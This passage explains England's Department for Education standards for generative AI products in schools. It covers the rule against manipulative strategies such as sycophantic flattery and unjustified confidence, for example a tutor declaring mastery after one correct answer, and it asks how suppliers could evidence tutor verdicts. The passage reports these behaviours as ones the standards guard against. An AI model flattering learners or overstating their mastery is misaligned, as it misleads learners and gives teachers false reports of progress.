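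### What England's standards say about flattery

In England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets product safety standards, mainly for companies that supply schools and colleges. The standards, updated in January, say that products should not use manipulative strategies. The first strategy listed is "sycophancy and flattery", with the example "That's a brilliant idea - you should do it!" The list also includes "unjustified confidence", which would cover a tutor that declares mastery after one right answer.

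Several of the other standards would improve the evidence behind a verdict. Products should ask learners to attempt a problem before explaining it, and should show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. They should also report to teachers how often each learner relies on the system instead of working through the problem, for example by revealing a worked solution or pasting in an answer. Teachers could then see which recorded successes were unaided.

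The Department for Education's standards are guidance, and they don't specify how to measure flattery or how much is too much. They say learners should face some obstacle, or need a teacher's approval, before switching to a mode that gives full solutions. But they treat testing and coaching as parts of the same mode and don't call for a separate examiner.

Suppliers are expected to back their claims with "robust and transparent evidence" and to test new versions before release. A school could therefore reasonably ask a supplier what share of the learners its tutor passed later passed an independent test, how long afterwards they took it, and whether the supplier has repeated the test since it last changed the model.
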